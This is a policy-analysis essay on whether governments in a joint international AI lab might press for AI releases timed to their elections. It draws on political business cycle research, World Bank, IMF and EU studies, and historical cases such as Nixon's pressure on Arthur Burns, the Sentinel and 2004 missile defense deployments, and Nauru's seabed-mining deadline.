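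The coalition result may be the most relevant to a joint lab. Afonso and colleagues suggest that parties sharing power watch one another more closely before a vote because a burst of spending may help one partner more than the others. Lab members would have even less to gain from a launch timed for a partner's election, since most of them would not be facing voters then. But they could trade favors, with each government accepting a partner's early launch in return for support before its own election.

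It is less clear that this wins votes. de Haan (2013) describes research by Brender and Drazen which found that election-year deficits reduce a government's chance of re-election. Cazals and Mandon list similar results for the United States, Israel and Colombian mayors, but opposite ones for Argentine governors and Brazilian mayors. To explain the difference, they cite Arvate and colleagues, who found that manipulation wins more votes when voters are less informed. Few voters would know that a lab had skipped two months of testing, so they may be less likely to punish a government for that than for a deficit reported in newspapers.

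### Nixon and the 1972 election

President Richard Nixon's tape recordings reveal what he intended before the American election of 1972, which budget statistics can't do. Nixon partly blamed a rise in unemployment for losing the 1960 election, and was determined not to let it happen again. The president has no vote on interest rates, which are set by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but Nixon had chosen its chairman, Arthur Burns, a loyal Republican and a respected economist. According to Drechsel, Nixon had 160 contacts with Federal Reserve officials in five and a half years, compared with 6 in Bill Clinton's eight years, and spoke with Burns every five days on average in the second half of 1971.

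*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes the relevant tapes. In October 1971 Burns told Nixon that banks already had plenty of money to lend, and Nixon dismissed the concern. On 10 December Burns called to report that the Federal Reserve had cut the rate at which it lends to banks, and said its policy committee would be put on notice to take more aggressive steps. Four days later the committee voted unanimously to take them, though two members recorded their reluctance and a third urged great caution. Nixon's staff also leaked hostile stories about Burns to the press, and Nixon made it clear to Burns that the president would choose new members of the Federal Reserve's board.

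Nixon knew that monetary policy takes months to affect the economy. In February 1972 he told Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns, "I really don't care what you do in April", but worried that tight money before then could hurt him in the November election.

The economy grew by 7.7% in 1972, and Nixon won in a landslide. Inflation rose from 3.6% that year to 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974, although an oil crisis and the end of price controls contributed. *The Political Business Cycle* (Abrams and Butkiewicz, 2012) concluded from further tapes that Nixon understood the risks and chose to accept long-term economic harm for short-term political benefit.

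Nixon's intent is clear, but his influence on Burns is harder to establish. Unemployment was around 6%, and many reputable economists thought the economy had room to grow. Burns may have sincerely believed that price controls would contain inflation while loose monetary policy created jobs. Abrams accepts that the question may never be settled, but doubts that Burns would have been so eager to loosen policy without the political connection. Abrams also cites earlier work with Iossifov, which found an election cycle in American monetary policy only when the president and the chairman of the Federal Reserve belonged to the same party. A lab director who owed the job to one member government might be open to similar pressure.

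Nixon's wage and price controls, the only ones in American history imposed in peacetime, are the closest match to a launch because he announced them on a single day in August 1971. Abrams and Butkiewicz, quoted by Econlib (2016), argue that Nixon wanted the controls to draw headlines away from his decision to stop exchanging dollars for gold, and that he knew they would do economic harm later. Abrams says in the University of Delaware's *Nixon tapes research unearths economic surprises* that the controls failed miserably, as Nixon had predicted.

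But the election was still 15 months away, and the pressure on the dollar helps explain why Nixon acted that August. The coming vote seems to have influenced the content of his announcement more than its timing. Burns had been recommending controls since May 1970 for economic reasons, so a president with an electoral motive could adopt a policy that a respected expert already supported.

### From budgets to a launch date

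It is risky to infer from the small average effect of elections on budgets that they would have little effect on launches. A government can adjust its budget by a tenth of a percent of GDP, but a launch either happens before polling day or does not. In the invented example, an electoral gain slightly below the threshold of about 2 units leaves the member's preferred launch date unchanged, while a gain slightly above it brings the date forward by almost four months. A weak electoral motive could therefore leave most launches unaffected but badly distort a few. Staged access would make the choice more gradual, like a budget decision.

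Tax increases are a better guide to election timing than total spending, because a government must choose a date for each one. Fuest and colleagues, cited by Afonso and colleagues, studied 22 countries between 1960 and 2014 and found that governments often postponed tax increases until after elections, especially increases in income tax and VAT. This is evidence that governments delay unpopular decisions, not that they hasten popular ones, and it supports the idea that a government would hold back an unpopular AI system until after a vote.

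Timing a launch for an election also takes luck, because the lab must have a system nearly ready in the months before the vote. With many members, though, at least one government is likely to have that luck. If each of the nine founders in Forethought's design held a national election every four years, on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one had an election due within six months would be about 70% at any moment. Snap elections might protect less against timed launches than against timed budgets, since a government needs months to plan new spending but a lab could release a finished model within days.

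The biggest difference from a joint lab is that governments in the budget studies were mostly spending their own money under their own authority. A member of such a lab would first have to win over the other members or the lab's staff, as Nixon had to win over Burns.

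## Do member governments bend international organizations to their own ends?

Powerful governments bend international organizations to their own ends, but usually in selected cases, and often by changing the speed or terms of a decision the organization would have made anyway. The best evidence comes from the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crises. Elections in member countries also matter, although in the European Union they seem on balance to slow decisions down.

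### Influence without enough votes

The United States has about 17% of the votes at the IMF, far too few to pass anything alone. *Controlling Institutions*, Stone's 2011 book based on the IMF's archives and interviews with its staff and directors, explains that the United States still controls the organization by using informal influence when the stakes are high. In ordinary times, members follow the formal rules.

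Stone treats such influence as part of an unwritten bargain. A country with a good alternative to the organization can't credibly promise to obey a decision that badly hurts it, so the other members tolerate occasional exceptions to keep it involved. The leading state has a reason to limit those exceptions, because an organization that everyone regards as its tool loses the legitimacy that made it useful. The bargain can fail if the organization accommodates the leading state too little or too much. The United States sidelined the UN Security Council when the Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, while the IMF followed American preferences so closely that it lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries.

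Member governments sit on the IMF's executive board, but the board is weak and leaves many decisions to the IMF's managers. In Stone's view, this preserves a back channel for the United States to exert influence through the managers. So handing decisions to professionals doesn't by itself keep politics out. Abecassis and colleagues want a joint lab's leaders to be free to act quickly, but that freedom would also leave a powerful member with fewer people to persuade.

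Votes and influence are even more clearly separate at the World Bank. *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (Kersting and Kilby, 2016) puts the American share of the vote at around 16%, too small to veto a project, and cites research showing that the board routinely approves items the United States opposes. Once the board has approved a loan, its members have no formal say in when the money goes out. If payments still follow American interests, the influence must be informal. Brookings' *The fate of the World Bank during a divided US government* lists some of the routes, including networks of officials, often led by the US Treasury, and the bank's own middle managers.

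The United States may not need to ask the World Bank for what it wants. Clark and Dolan (2020) conclude in *Pleasing the Principal* that their evidence on the bank's policymaking fits better with staff anticipating what the United States wants than with governments trading favors. At a joint lab, testers who knew that the host country would vote in May might similarly finish their report in April without anyone asking them to.

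### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

Researchers can rarely observe informal influence, so they look for moments when a country suddenly becomes more useful to a great power. The UN Security Council provides many such moments. Five of its 15 members are permanent and have a veto. The other ten serve for two years and can't run again immediately, so each one's usefulness rises and falls on known dates.

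In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the American aid that developing countries received while they held a Security Council seat with what the same countries received at other times, using records from 1946 to 2001. They allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. A seat raised American aid by 59% on average, or roughly $16 million a year for a country receiving the sample's average of about $26 million. This estimate is imprecise and meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

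The timing of the aid is more convincing evidence than the average increase. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the council. Members gained essentially nothing in the third of years with the fewest mentions, but their American aid rose by almost 170% in the third with the most. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance and can't predict which crises will occur during their term, so this difference is unlikely to reflect which countries win seats. Aid was no higher than usual the year before a country was elected, and it returned almost to its earlier level after the country left the council.

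Aid from UN agencies rose by 8% on average, which could be chance, but by about 53% in high-profile years. UNICEF, the children's agency, seemed to account for the UN result, and the United States has long had great control over that agency. The smaller average effect makes sense if governments find it harder to steer money through officials from many countries than through their own officials.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, found a similar pattern at the World Bank, using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Temporary council members received more projects, though their loans were no larger. Their study of the IMF, *Global horse trading*, covered 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. It found that council members were more likely to be in an IMF program, and some evidence that their programs came with fewer conditions.

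All three studies measure which countries held a seat, not how they voted. They give strong evidence that lenders and donors favor countries whose votes matter, but they can't show that the money changed any votes. Threats may also play a part. Yemen, for example, lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

By one standard index, each temporary member of the UN Security Council has less than 0.2% of the voting power, because permanent members can veto and resolutions usually have votes to spare. Great powers apparently seek their votes anyway. In a joint lab, a larger partner might likewise offer a small member computing time or a trade concession for its vote on a release, even if that vote would rarely be decisive, and the deal might never appear in the lab's minutes.

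### Faster payments before a friend's election

The research closest to the timing of an AI release concerns how quickly the World Bank pays out loans. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Kersting and Kilby (2014) measured how many months the bank took to pay out a quarter of the loan for each of 5,367 investment projects. The bank approved the projects between 1984 and 2010, and they were under way in the run-up to 316 competitive elections for national leaders in 89 countries.

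Kersting and Kilby measured each government's friendliness to the United States by how often it voted with the United States on UN resolutions that the State Department had called important. The table compares the predicted wait for a government one standard deviation less friendly than average with the predicted wait for a government one standard deviation friendlier than average.

| Government's UN voting | No election approaching | Election within 12 months |
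|---|---|---|
| Often against the US | 39.6 months | 41.9 months |
| Often with the US | 32.7 months | 30.4 months |

Governments friendly to the United States got their money sooner even when no election was near, but an approaching election widened the gap from about 7 months to more than 11. The bank sped up payments to friendly governments when they most needed something to show voters, and slowed payments to governments the United States might have been glad to see lose. In the terms used for a joint lab, speeding up payments is a push and slowing them is a block. In both cases the election was in the country receiving the money rather than in the United States, the influential member.

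The effect appeared where the formal decision had already been made and staff controlled the pace. Approvals of new loans rose little if at all before elections, and any rise did not depend on friendship with the United States. Kersting and Kilby suspect that new projects take too long to prepare. They also found no effect on policy loans, which support a government's reforms. These loans pay out within months anyway, and the attached reforms may embarrass the government.

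This evidence is indirect, since no document in the study records an American request. Another possibility is that friendly governments were better at hurrying the bank's staff themselves. But that would not easily explain why payments to unfriendly governments slowed just when those governments also had the most reason to hurry.

The size of the same effect at a lab depends on whether it is carried over as a number of months or as a share of the waiting time. In the invented example with a best release date of 6.9 months, launching two months early would raise the risk of an accident from 5% to about 7.5%, and the group would lose about 5 units. But two months is only about 7% of the usual wait for a friendly borrower. If influence shortened the lab's testing by 7%, the release would come two weeks early and the group would lose almost nothing. We can't tell from the World Bank figures which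 comparison is better.

### Trouble at home as a reason to use the organization

American influence on the World Bank also seems to depend on politics in Washington. Congress controls direct American aid but has little say over the bank's daily decisions. A president who faces a hostile Congress therefore has more reason to work through the bank.

Kersting and Kilby tested this in their 2016 paper by rerunning four earlier studies that one or both of them had written. They separated the years in which the president's party controlled both houses of Congress from the years of divided government. In all four studies, the signs of American influence came mainly from the years of divided government.

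One of the four papers, by Kilby and Michaelowa, is relevant to the design of a safety board because it examines a nominally independent evaluator that seems to have favored countries while they were temporarily important. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group re-examines a quarter of finished projects and rates them on a six-point scale. In a sample of 1,500 projects from 120 countries, ratings were 0.22 points higher if the borrower sat on the UN Security Council when the evaluators issued them, after controlling for the rating that the bank's operating staff had already given. Membership when the bank first approved the project made no detectable difference. The increase was 0.29 points under divided government in the US. When one party controlled Congress and the presidency, it was only 0.06 points and could not be distinguished from zero.

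Another study found that the bank enforced its conditions selectively. Among countries that had made no voting concessions to the United States at the UN, those with high inflation received smaller payments, as one would expect if the bank was checking their economic policies. Among countries that had made such concessions, inflation seemed not to affect payments. A lab could apply its safety thresholds just as unevenly without changing the thresholds.

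Kersting and Kilby make a fairly modest claim about divided government. They don't argue that influence disappears when one party controls Washington, and their samples for those years are much smaller. But later work points in the same direction. Duck of Minerva's *Divided Government and Multilateral Assistance* (2026) summarizes new research finding that American administrations often turn to multilateral lenders when an opposition Congress blocks their own aid. It gives the example of 2024, when the Republican House held up assistance to Ukraine and the World Bank approved $4.7 billion in new lending. The article, published before the 2026 midterm elections, suggests that an opposition Congress could lead even the Trump administration, which has been hostile to such organizations, to use them more.

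A joint lab could offer governments a similar way around their parliaments. If legislators refused to pay for a national AI system in hospitals or the armed forces, ministers might press the lab for early access instead. The other member governments would see a request for a faster release but might not know that a lost vote at home had prompted it.

### When a member has an election of its own

In 2013 the Irish presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers postponed negotiations on new emission limits for cars until after Germany's federal election. The Council adopted the limits soon after Angela Merkel won. *Negotiating under Political Uncertainty* (Kleine and Minaudier, 2019) examined whether such delays are common, using more than 14,000 proposals for EU legislation introduced between 1976 and 2006. It found that a proposal still under negotiation was significantly less likely to pass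 on a given day when a national election was pending. The effect was strongest for close elections in large member states.

Kleine and Minaudier attribute the delays to uncertainty. A government that might lose an election prefers to stay vague at home, so it avoids taking a position in Brussels that could contradict its campaign. This can slow negotiations even on subjects that few voters care about. Under some conditions, a close election affected the chance of agreement more than the choice between majority voting and unanimity did. Most of the proposals eventually became law, so the elections mainly delayed legislation.

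Other research on the EU finds that governments seek visible gains before elections. In *Responsive Governance in the European Union*, Schneider (2016) studied how 28 member governments bargained and ran a survey experiment in Germany. Schneider argues that governments defend positions that favor their own constituents and bargain harder for them, especially before national elections. Kleine and Minaudier describe Schneider's earlier work on the EU budget, which found that governments facing elections received a disproportionate share of transfers. Other governments went along because they expected the same help before their own elections.

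These findings are compatible if a government wants to deliver good news before an election and put off hard choices until afterward. Regional funding is welcome almost everywhere, while emission limits please some German voters and alarm others. An AI release could be like either. A free tutor for schoolchildren might be as welcome as a new road, but a system that can do an accountant's job would force a government to take sides. The EU record suggests that partners would often accommodate the government in both cases, by speeding up the tutor's release and allowing the other system to be delayed.

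The incumbent's partners may also want to complete a decision before the vote if they expect the next government to be more hostile to it. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, a model of international bargaining in which one side may lose office, finds that the threat of a change of government can help or wreck a deal. In that model, a deal made before the election becomes the starting point for any later renegotiation. A new government could renegotiate the terms of a hosted service but could do nothing about published weights, so partners who feared a cautious successor would have a particular reason to publish early.

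Elections can also affect the terms of a decision without affecting its date. Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections*, found that IMF loans negotiated within six months before a democratic election had less stringent requirements for labor market reform than loans negotiated further from a vote. A government can plausibly tell the IMF that harsh terms would get the people who have to carry them out voted out of office. However, Rickard and Caraway found no evidence that governments timed their negotiations to exploit this advantage. According to Kleine and Minaudier, Stone found in separate work that governments facing elections prefer to wait until afterwards to turn to the IMF.

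### The IMF and Argentina, 2018

The dispute over the IMF's loan to Argentina shows how hard it is to judge a single case. In May 2018, after a drought and a run on the peso, President Mauricio Macri asked the IMF for help. The board approved $50 billion in June and raised the total to about $57 billion in October, the largest loan in the IMF's history. That was nearly 13 times Argentina's quota, its financial share in the organization, when the normal limit was 4.35 times. The IMF had paid out about $44 billion by October 2019, when Macri was up for reelection.

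Macri's opponents saw the loan as an attempt to keep a friend of President Donald Trump in power. Argentine newspapers later reported that Mauricio Claver-Carone, who had represented the United States at the IMF, had linked American support for the loan to Macri's chances of re-election. This is also the kind of case in which Stone expects American influence, because an important country urgently needed money and received an exception to the normal rules.

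The IMF said it was responding to a real crisis. In its December 2021 review of the program, it described an effort to restore investors' confidence and concluded that the strategy was too fragile for Argentina's economic problems and political realities. At the start, the Argentine government had ruled out restructuring its debt or controlling the flow of capital, and the program was built around those limits.

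The timing gives some support to both accounts. The run on the peso determined when Argentina asked for help, 17 months before the election, so it is hard to argue that anyone chose the date. The size of the loan and the speed of the payments are more suspicious. But after Macri did badly in a primary in August 2019, the IMF held back a payment of about $5.4 billion that Argentina had expected in September, and Macri lost the election. If the IMF had been determined to help him win, it would have made the payment, unless its leaders had decided that he was going to lose anyway.

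The case also fits poorly with the findings on divided government, because Republicans controlled both houses of Congress throughout 2018. In Trump's second term, when Republicans again controlled Congress, the United States directly supported another Argentine president, Javier Milei, with $20 billion. Duck of Minerva describes this support as an apparently successful effort to shore up his presidency.

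Even with stronger evidence of American pressure in 2018, the motive would be hard to judge, because the United States wanted Macri to win but may also have believed, with some reason, that Argentina needed the money. Similarly, a member government of the lab could ask for an early release that would help an ally in an election but that a fair-minded safety board might have approved anyway.

### The United States and OPEC+, 2022

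OPEC+ is a group of oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, that agree on production limits. On 5 October 2022 it announced it would cut its targets by 2 million barrels a day from November. The United States, which is not a member, was due to hold congressional elections on 8 November, and gasoline prices were a prominent issue.

A week later the Saudi foreign ministry revealed that the American government had suggested postponing the decision for a month. The ministry said the Saudis had replied that economic analyses showed a delay would do harm. It also said the members had decided unanimously and on purely economic grounds. The ministry did not mention the elections, but a month's delay would have kept the cut from starting until after the vote.

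The White House did not deny asking for a delay. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said American officials had given the Saudis an analysis showing no market reason for a cut, and had told them they could easily wait until the next meeting to see how conditions developed. Kirby also accused Saudi Arabia of helping Russia earn more from oil during the war in Ukraine, and claimed that other members had privately opposed the cut but felt coerced into supporting it. The administration denied any connection with the elections.

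Both sides therefore agree that the request was made but disagree about the reason for it. Later prices don't resolve this disagreement. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell from above $90 a barrel in early October to below $80 in early December, which fits the Saudi fear of weakening demand. But a lower price harms exporters and helps importers, so honest Saudi and American analysts could reach opposite conclusions about whether a delay would have been harmful.

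A request for one more month at a joint lab will often look like this, small and technically justified, with no need for anyone to mention the election. But the American request failed. The United States had no vote in OPEC+, and Saudi Arabia stood to lose revenue by agreeing. If Kirby's account of the other members was correct, Saudi Arabia was the government that bent OPEC+ to its own ends.

### Why formal independence is not enough

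Some international organizations resist their members much better than others. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, a 2017 article, the political scientist Ranjit Lall tried to explain why. Lall compared roughly fifty organizations, using evaluations by donor governments to measure their performance. Lall also measured policy autonomy, meaning the freedom staff have in practice to set and carry out policy without interference from member states. This measure relied partly on a survey of the organizations' staff, and Lall compared the results with each organization's formal independence.

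Organizations with more autonomy in practice performed better, but formal independence did not guarantee that autonomy and was not reliably linked to performance. Lall concludes that the main obstacle to good performance is governments using organizations for narrow national interests. Much earlier theory had assumed it was officials pursuing their own aims.

Lall found two better sources of autonomy. One is a lasting alliance with outside groups, such as charities, companies or other international bodies, which can supply money and information and object when a government interferes. The other is technically complex work, which ministers find hard to direct because they can't easily follow it. Lall illustrates this with two UN food agencies based in Rome. The World Food Programme, which delivers much of its aid together with charities, had more freedom from governments and a better record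 than the Food and Agriculture Organization.

The statistics compare organizations in a single period, so success may be the reason governments leave some organizations alone, rather than the result. Staff may also overestimate their own freedom. But the finding is consistent with the World Bank research, in which American interests seem to have had influence despite an independent evaluation group and a rule that keeps the board out of payments.

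A joint lab would have plenty of technical complexity, though it would protect some decisions better than others. Few ministers could tell a laboratory how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. Any minister can understand a release date. A government could leave the tests entirely to the experts and still insist that they finish by the first of the month. (Ways of protecting the staff from such demands come later.)

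### From loans and laws to a release date

Few people notice when the World Bank pays out money for a road project two months early, but journalists and rival companies would probably notice if a lab brought forward an announced launch. Governments may therefore find it easier to influence steps that outsiders can't see, such as the length of a test, the order in which ministries get access, or the choice of a provisional date. These steps also resemble the bank's payments in that a lab's staff might control them after the governing board has given its approval.

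The lab would also have fewer chances to compromise. The IMF can lend somewhat more or ask for somewhat less reform, and the EU can give one government a larger transfer this year and its neighbor a larger one the next. A lab that published open weights could not make concessions like these, and might have to satisfy a member with favors in other areas.

In Stone's account, the leading state restrains itself because it expects to need the organization again. That restraint might be weaker at a lab close to building a very powerful system. If a government believed that one early release would decide a military or commercial race, it would have little reason to save its influence for later. The United States would also have an unusually good alternative to a lab like the one Forethought proposes, since it controls most of the world's AI computing capacity. EFAI has no member in that position.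 Stone finds that in organizations without a dominant state, a few major states negotiate and share the informal influence. At EFAI, those would most likely be France and Germany.

Most of the lending studies describe pressure from a superpower on behalf of much poorer countries. Rich lab members would depend less on one another's money, but they might depend heavily on American chips or German data centers. The EU studies involve more equal partners, so they are probably a better guide to how lab members would treat one another's elections. If close races in large countries slowed a lab as they slow the EU, delays could be frequent, because at least one of the lab's members would usually be close to an election. Kleine says large members could possibly coordinate their election dates, but notes that constitutions would be an obstacle.

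Outsiders would also struggle to detect the pattern. Kersting and Kilby needed thousands of projects to find a shift of about two months, and Kleine and Minaudier had 14,000 proposals. A lab that released three systems a year would have only 90 releases to study after three decades.

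## What happens when a government forces an early launch?

A joint lab offers so few releases to study that much of the evidence about early launches has to come from individual cases. In two well-documented cases from American missile defense, in 1967 and 2002, a president with an election one or two years away ordered a system deployed before tests had shown that it worked. In a third case, the Pacific island state of Nauru tried to force an international body to decide on deep-sea mining by a fixed date.

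None of these cases closely matches a joint lab. A single government made the missile decisions and had no partners to persuade. A missile defense that fails leaves people unprotected, whereas a faulty AI system might harm them directly. The seabed case involves about 170 partners, but that body regulates a technology it doesn't own.

### Sentinel, 1967

By the mid-1960s the US Army was developing Nike-X, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, unanimously wanted to deploy it, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, disagreed. He argued that the Soviet Union could overcome the system for about a quarter of what it would cost to build (Baucom, *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1989).

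President Lyndon Johnson heard both sides of the debate over missile defence on 4 January 1967. The White House notes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), show that all five current and former science and research advisers who spoke opposed a full system. Most also saw no need for a smaller "thin" system to defend against China, though one would have accepted it if it helped to start arms talks with Moscow. Herbert York, a former head of research at the Pentagon, made the best argument about timing. He said the United States lost little by waiting, because research was producing a better potential system every year and the Soviet system was too poor to require a response. McNamara called the case for a thin system marginal and warned that, once begun, it would be "virtually impossible to stop".

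McNamara later said publicly that the scientists had agreed unanimously. But according to Baucom, he had avoided asking the Pentagon's research director at the time, who thought missile defense feasible. So the opponents of deployment were also managing the expert advice.

Johnson postponed the decision. At McNamara's suggestion, the January budget set aside about $375 million for deployment in case arms talks failed to start. In June the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defense when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. About a week before the meeting, China had announced its first hydrogen bomb test. The January compromise had delayed the decision by half a year, but it also meant that Johnson now had to give Congress an answer.

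The technology was not ready. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara had said only that it might be feasible to start production and deployment together. On 2 August 1967 Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, reported McNamara's view that the Pentagon could not sensibly place the first production orders before December because of "unresolved development problems" (*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967). In the same memorandum, Rostow gave the date of the speech that would announce deployment. Spartan, the long-range interceptor on which the thin system depended, did not fly until March 1968.

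McNamara gave the speech in San Francisco on 18 September. He spent most of it explaining why a defense against Soviet missiles would be futile. Near the end he announced a thin system against China, later named Sentinel, with production to begin at the end of the year.

The public reason for acting in 1967 was that China might be able to attack the United States with long-range missiles by the mid-1970s. But McNamara had told Congress earlier that year that the United States could build a thin defense faster than China could build the missiles, and so had no reason to start until China did. A few months after the speech, officials said the Chinese program was running a year behind expectations. China did not fly an intercontinental missile over its full range until 1980.

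#### Was it the election?

In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (anti-ballistic missile), Halperin (1972) attributed the decision to a mixture of bureaucratic and domestic politics, including the election due in 1968. Halperin, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, had taken part in the process but acknowledged that some of the observations rested on guesses about what others wanted.

Baucom, drawing partly on Halperin, explains that Johnson expected the Republicans to make an issue of defense, and that missile defense was becoming a symbol of being prepared. The election also gave Johnson a reason for restraint, since an expensive system that didn't work would have embarrassed him. A thin system reduced both risks because supporters could call it a first step, and it cost a fraction of the $40 billion McNamara expected a full one to reach.

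Several of Johnson's old Senate colleagues and the Joint Chiefs also wanted deployment. In a passage Krepon quotes in *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses* (2009), Halperin writes that Johnson and McNamara were already at odds over Vietnam, and that McNamara was unwilling to risk a complete break over missile defense. Twenty years after the speech, McNamara said its last part was there only because of political pressure from Congress, which had appropriated the money and was pushing for a thicker system.

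A Department of Defense (1968) memo gives a more mundane explanation, describing the decision as marginal and saying that officials had assumed "it would be hard not to buy some new system". Time's *The ABM* said that domestic politics had counted at least as much as foreign threats, and repeated a joke that Sentinel was a defense against Republicans. People therefore suspected an electoral motive at the time, but no document from Johnson confirms it. The case for it rests on good circumstantial evidence and an insider's interpretation.

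#### What became of Sentinel

Johnson gained nothing from it at the polls, because he withdrew from the race in March 1968. By that spring the Pentagon's cost estimate had risen from $4.5 billion to about $5.8 billion. At the January meeting, McNamara had predicted an overrun of roughly that size.

The thin system also proved hard to keep limited. Johnson had let McNamara announce it in his own way, provided that supporters of a larger system could treat it as a first step. The Joint Chiefs and leading senators promptly described it as the beginning of a defense against the Soviet Union. According to Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the first construction looked the same as what that defense would have needed. At a joint lab, a member that failed to get a full release might likewise accept a small one, then treat its partners' consent as agreement in principle to a full one.

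After winning the election, Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. Safeguard used much of the same technology to protect American missiles instead of cities. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* attributes the change of purpose to the different domestic politics facing the two presidents. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited such defenses, and in early 1976 the United States closed the only site it had completed. Reversing the decision therefore took more than eight years, a change of president and an agreement with the Soviet Union.

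### Missile defense by 2004

On 17 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that he had ordered a new missile defense system to begin operating in 2004. Its interceptors, based in Alaska and California, each release a "kill vehicle" that is supposed to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. Six days before the announcement, a test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket.

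| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1999 to October 2002 | Interceptors hit the target in five of seven tests |
| 11 December 2002 | An eighth test fails |
| 17 December 2002 | Bush announces the order to deploy |
| July 2004 | The first interceptor goes into its silo in Alaska |
| End of September 2004 | Planned date for the system to go on alert |
| 2 November 2004 | Presidential election |
| December 2004 | Test interceptor fails to leave its silo |
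| February 2005 | Test interceptor again fails to leave its silo |
| September 2006 | First hit by an interceptor of the deployed type |

The Pentagon did not try to intercept a target between the order and the election. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in April 2004 that problems with the interceptors had delayed the planned tests by more than ten months. GAO expected the system's effectiveness to be "largely unproven" when it went on alert, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

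Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's director of testing, wrote that even two successful intercepts before the deadline would have left limited confidence in the system. Five hits in eight attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate from about 25% to 91%. Two more hits would have narrowed that range only to about 35% to 93%. The earlier tests had also used a substitute rocket, so they revealed even less about the interceptors going into the silos.

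The tests that followed the election exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. A software check stopped the December launch, and in February a piece of ground equipment failed to move out of the way. Neither fault had anything to do with hitting a warhead, and both were fairly easy to fix. A few extra months of testing may reveal little about a system's average reliability but still catch a defect that would have made it useless in an attack.

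The visible parts of the program kept to the schedule much better than the tests did. GAO reported in March 2005 that by the end of September 2004 the Pentagon had done what it needed to field a first capability, including putting interceptors in the ground and upgrading radars. Bush praised the system in an August 2004 campaign speech at a Boeing plant in Pennsylvania. The administration did not declare the system operational that year, but having interceptors in silos may have been enough for the election.

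#### The argument from North Korea

Supporters of the 2004 date argued that an attack could come before the system was perfected. North Korea had fired a multistage rocket over Japan in 1998, and in the weeks around Bush's order it expelled international nuclear inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had no defense against a long-range missile. Even an interceptor that worked half the time might save a city, and an attacker unsure whether it worked might hesitate. Supporters also expected to learn from building and operating the system, since the Pentagon needed a site in Alaska for realistic tests anyway.

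The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *Technical Realities* (2004) that the system would have "no demonstrated defensive capability" and that official claims about its reliability were irresponsible. The group wanted Congress to require realistic tests before any deployment. It also pointed out that the first target was a missile North Korea might deploy later, so on this view the Pentagon had time to test.

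Later events partly support each side. North Korea tested a long-range missile in July 2006, and the Pentagon put the defense on alert for it. The missile failed less than a minute into its flight, so the interceptors were not used. The first successful test of the deployed type of interceptor came about eight weeks later. North Korea did not test a true intercontinental missile until 2017. Delaying deployment by two years would therefore have reduced the United States' actual protection only a little, though nobody could have known that in 2002.

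Haste also cost money. Speeding up the first stage let the Pentagon field equipment sooner, but in smaller numbers than planned. GAO reported that contractors across the wider missile defense program overspent by about $458 million, or 14%, in fiscal 2005. Most of the overrun came from developing the ground-based system. The Pentagon later had to refurbish early interceptors, but it never withdrew the system and had expanded it to 44 interceptors by 2017.

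The evidence for an electoral motive is weaker here than for Sentinel. The planned alert date, at the end of September, invited suspicion because it fell about five weeks before the vote. But it also coincided with the end of the US fiscal year, and since 2001 the Pentagon had been planning an Alaskan test site that could double as an emergency defense in 2004. Bush had promised missile defense in the 2000 campaign, so keeping the promise within one term was an ordinary political aim. No participant has given an account like Halperin's, and the case for an electoral motive rests almost entirely on the timing.

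### Nauru and the two-year rule

Parts of the deep ocean floor are rich in nickel, cobalt and copper. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining beyond any country's waters and is supposed to manage it for the benefit of humanity. A company that wants to mine there needs a member state to sponsor it. Nauru, which has about 12,000 people and has used up most of the phosphate its economy once depended on, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of a Canadian firm now called The Metals Company. Nauru would share in the income from mining.

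The International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining, and members who disliked mining could have kept negotiations going indefinitely. But as Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) explains, a 1994 agreement lets a state sponsoring a company that intends to apply ask the Authority's Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan using whatever standards exist.

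Nauru invoked the rule in June 2021, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023. It argued publicly that the world needed these metals for batteries and clean energy, and that companies needed legal certainty. NORI's parent company also had its own reasons to want a deadline, because it was about to sell shares to the public in New York. Opponents replied that nobody had ever mined the deep sea commercially and that scientists knew little about how mining would affect life there. Environmental research was the closest equivalent to a test result in this case, and the deadline applied whether or not that research was complete.

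#### What happened at the deadline

The deadline passed without rules. No one had applied by then either (International Seabed Authority, 2023), so the Council did not have to decide whether it was obliged to approve an application, which members disagreed about. News reports at the time, such as TerraDaily's, described a duty to consider applications but not necessarily to grant them.

Two weeks later the Council declared that commercial mining should not take place without rules, and said it intended to adopt them in 2025. Its chairman called 2025 an indicative target, not a deadline. In effect, the Council had replaced a deadline that one member could enforce with an unenforceable target. Nauru had still gained something, because the Authority had worked to its timetable for two years and members had to agree on what they would do if an application arrived.

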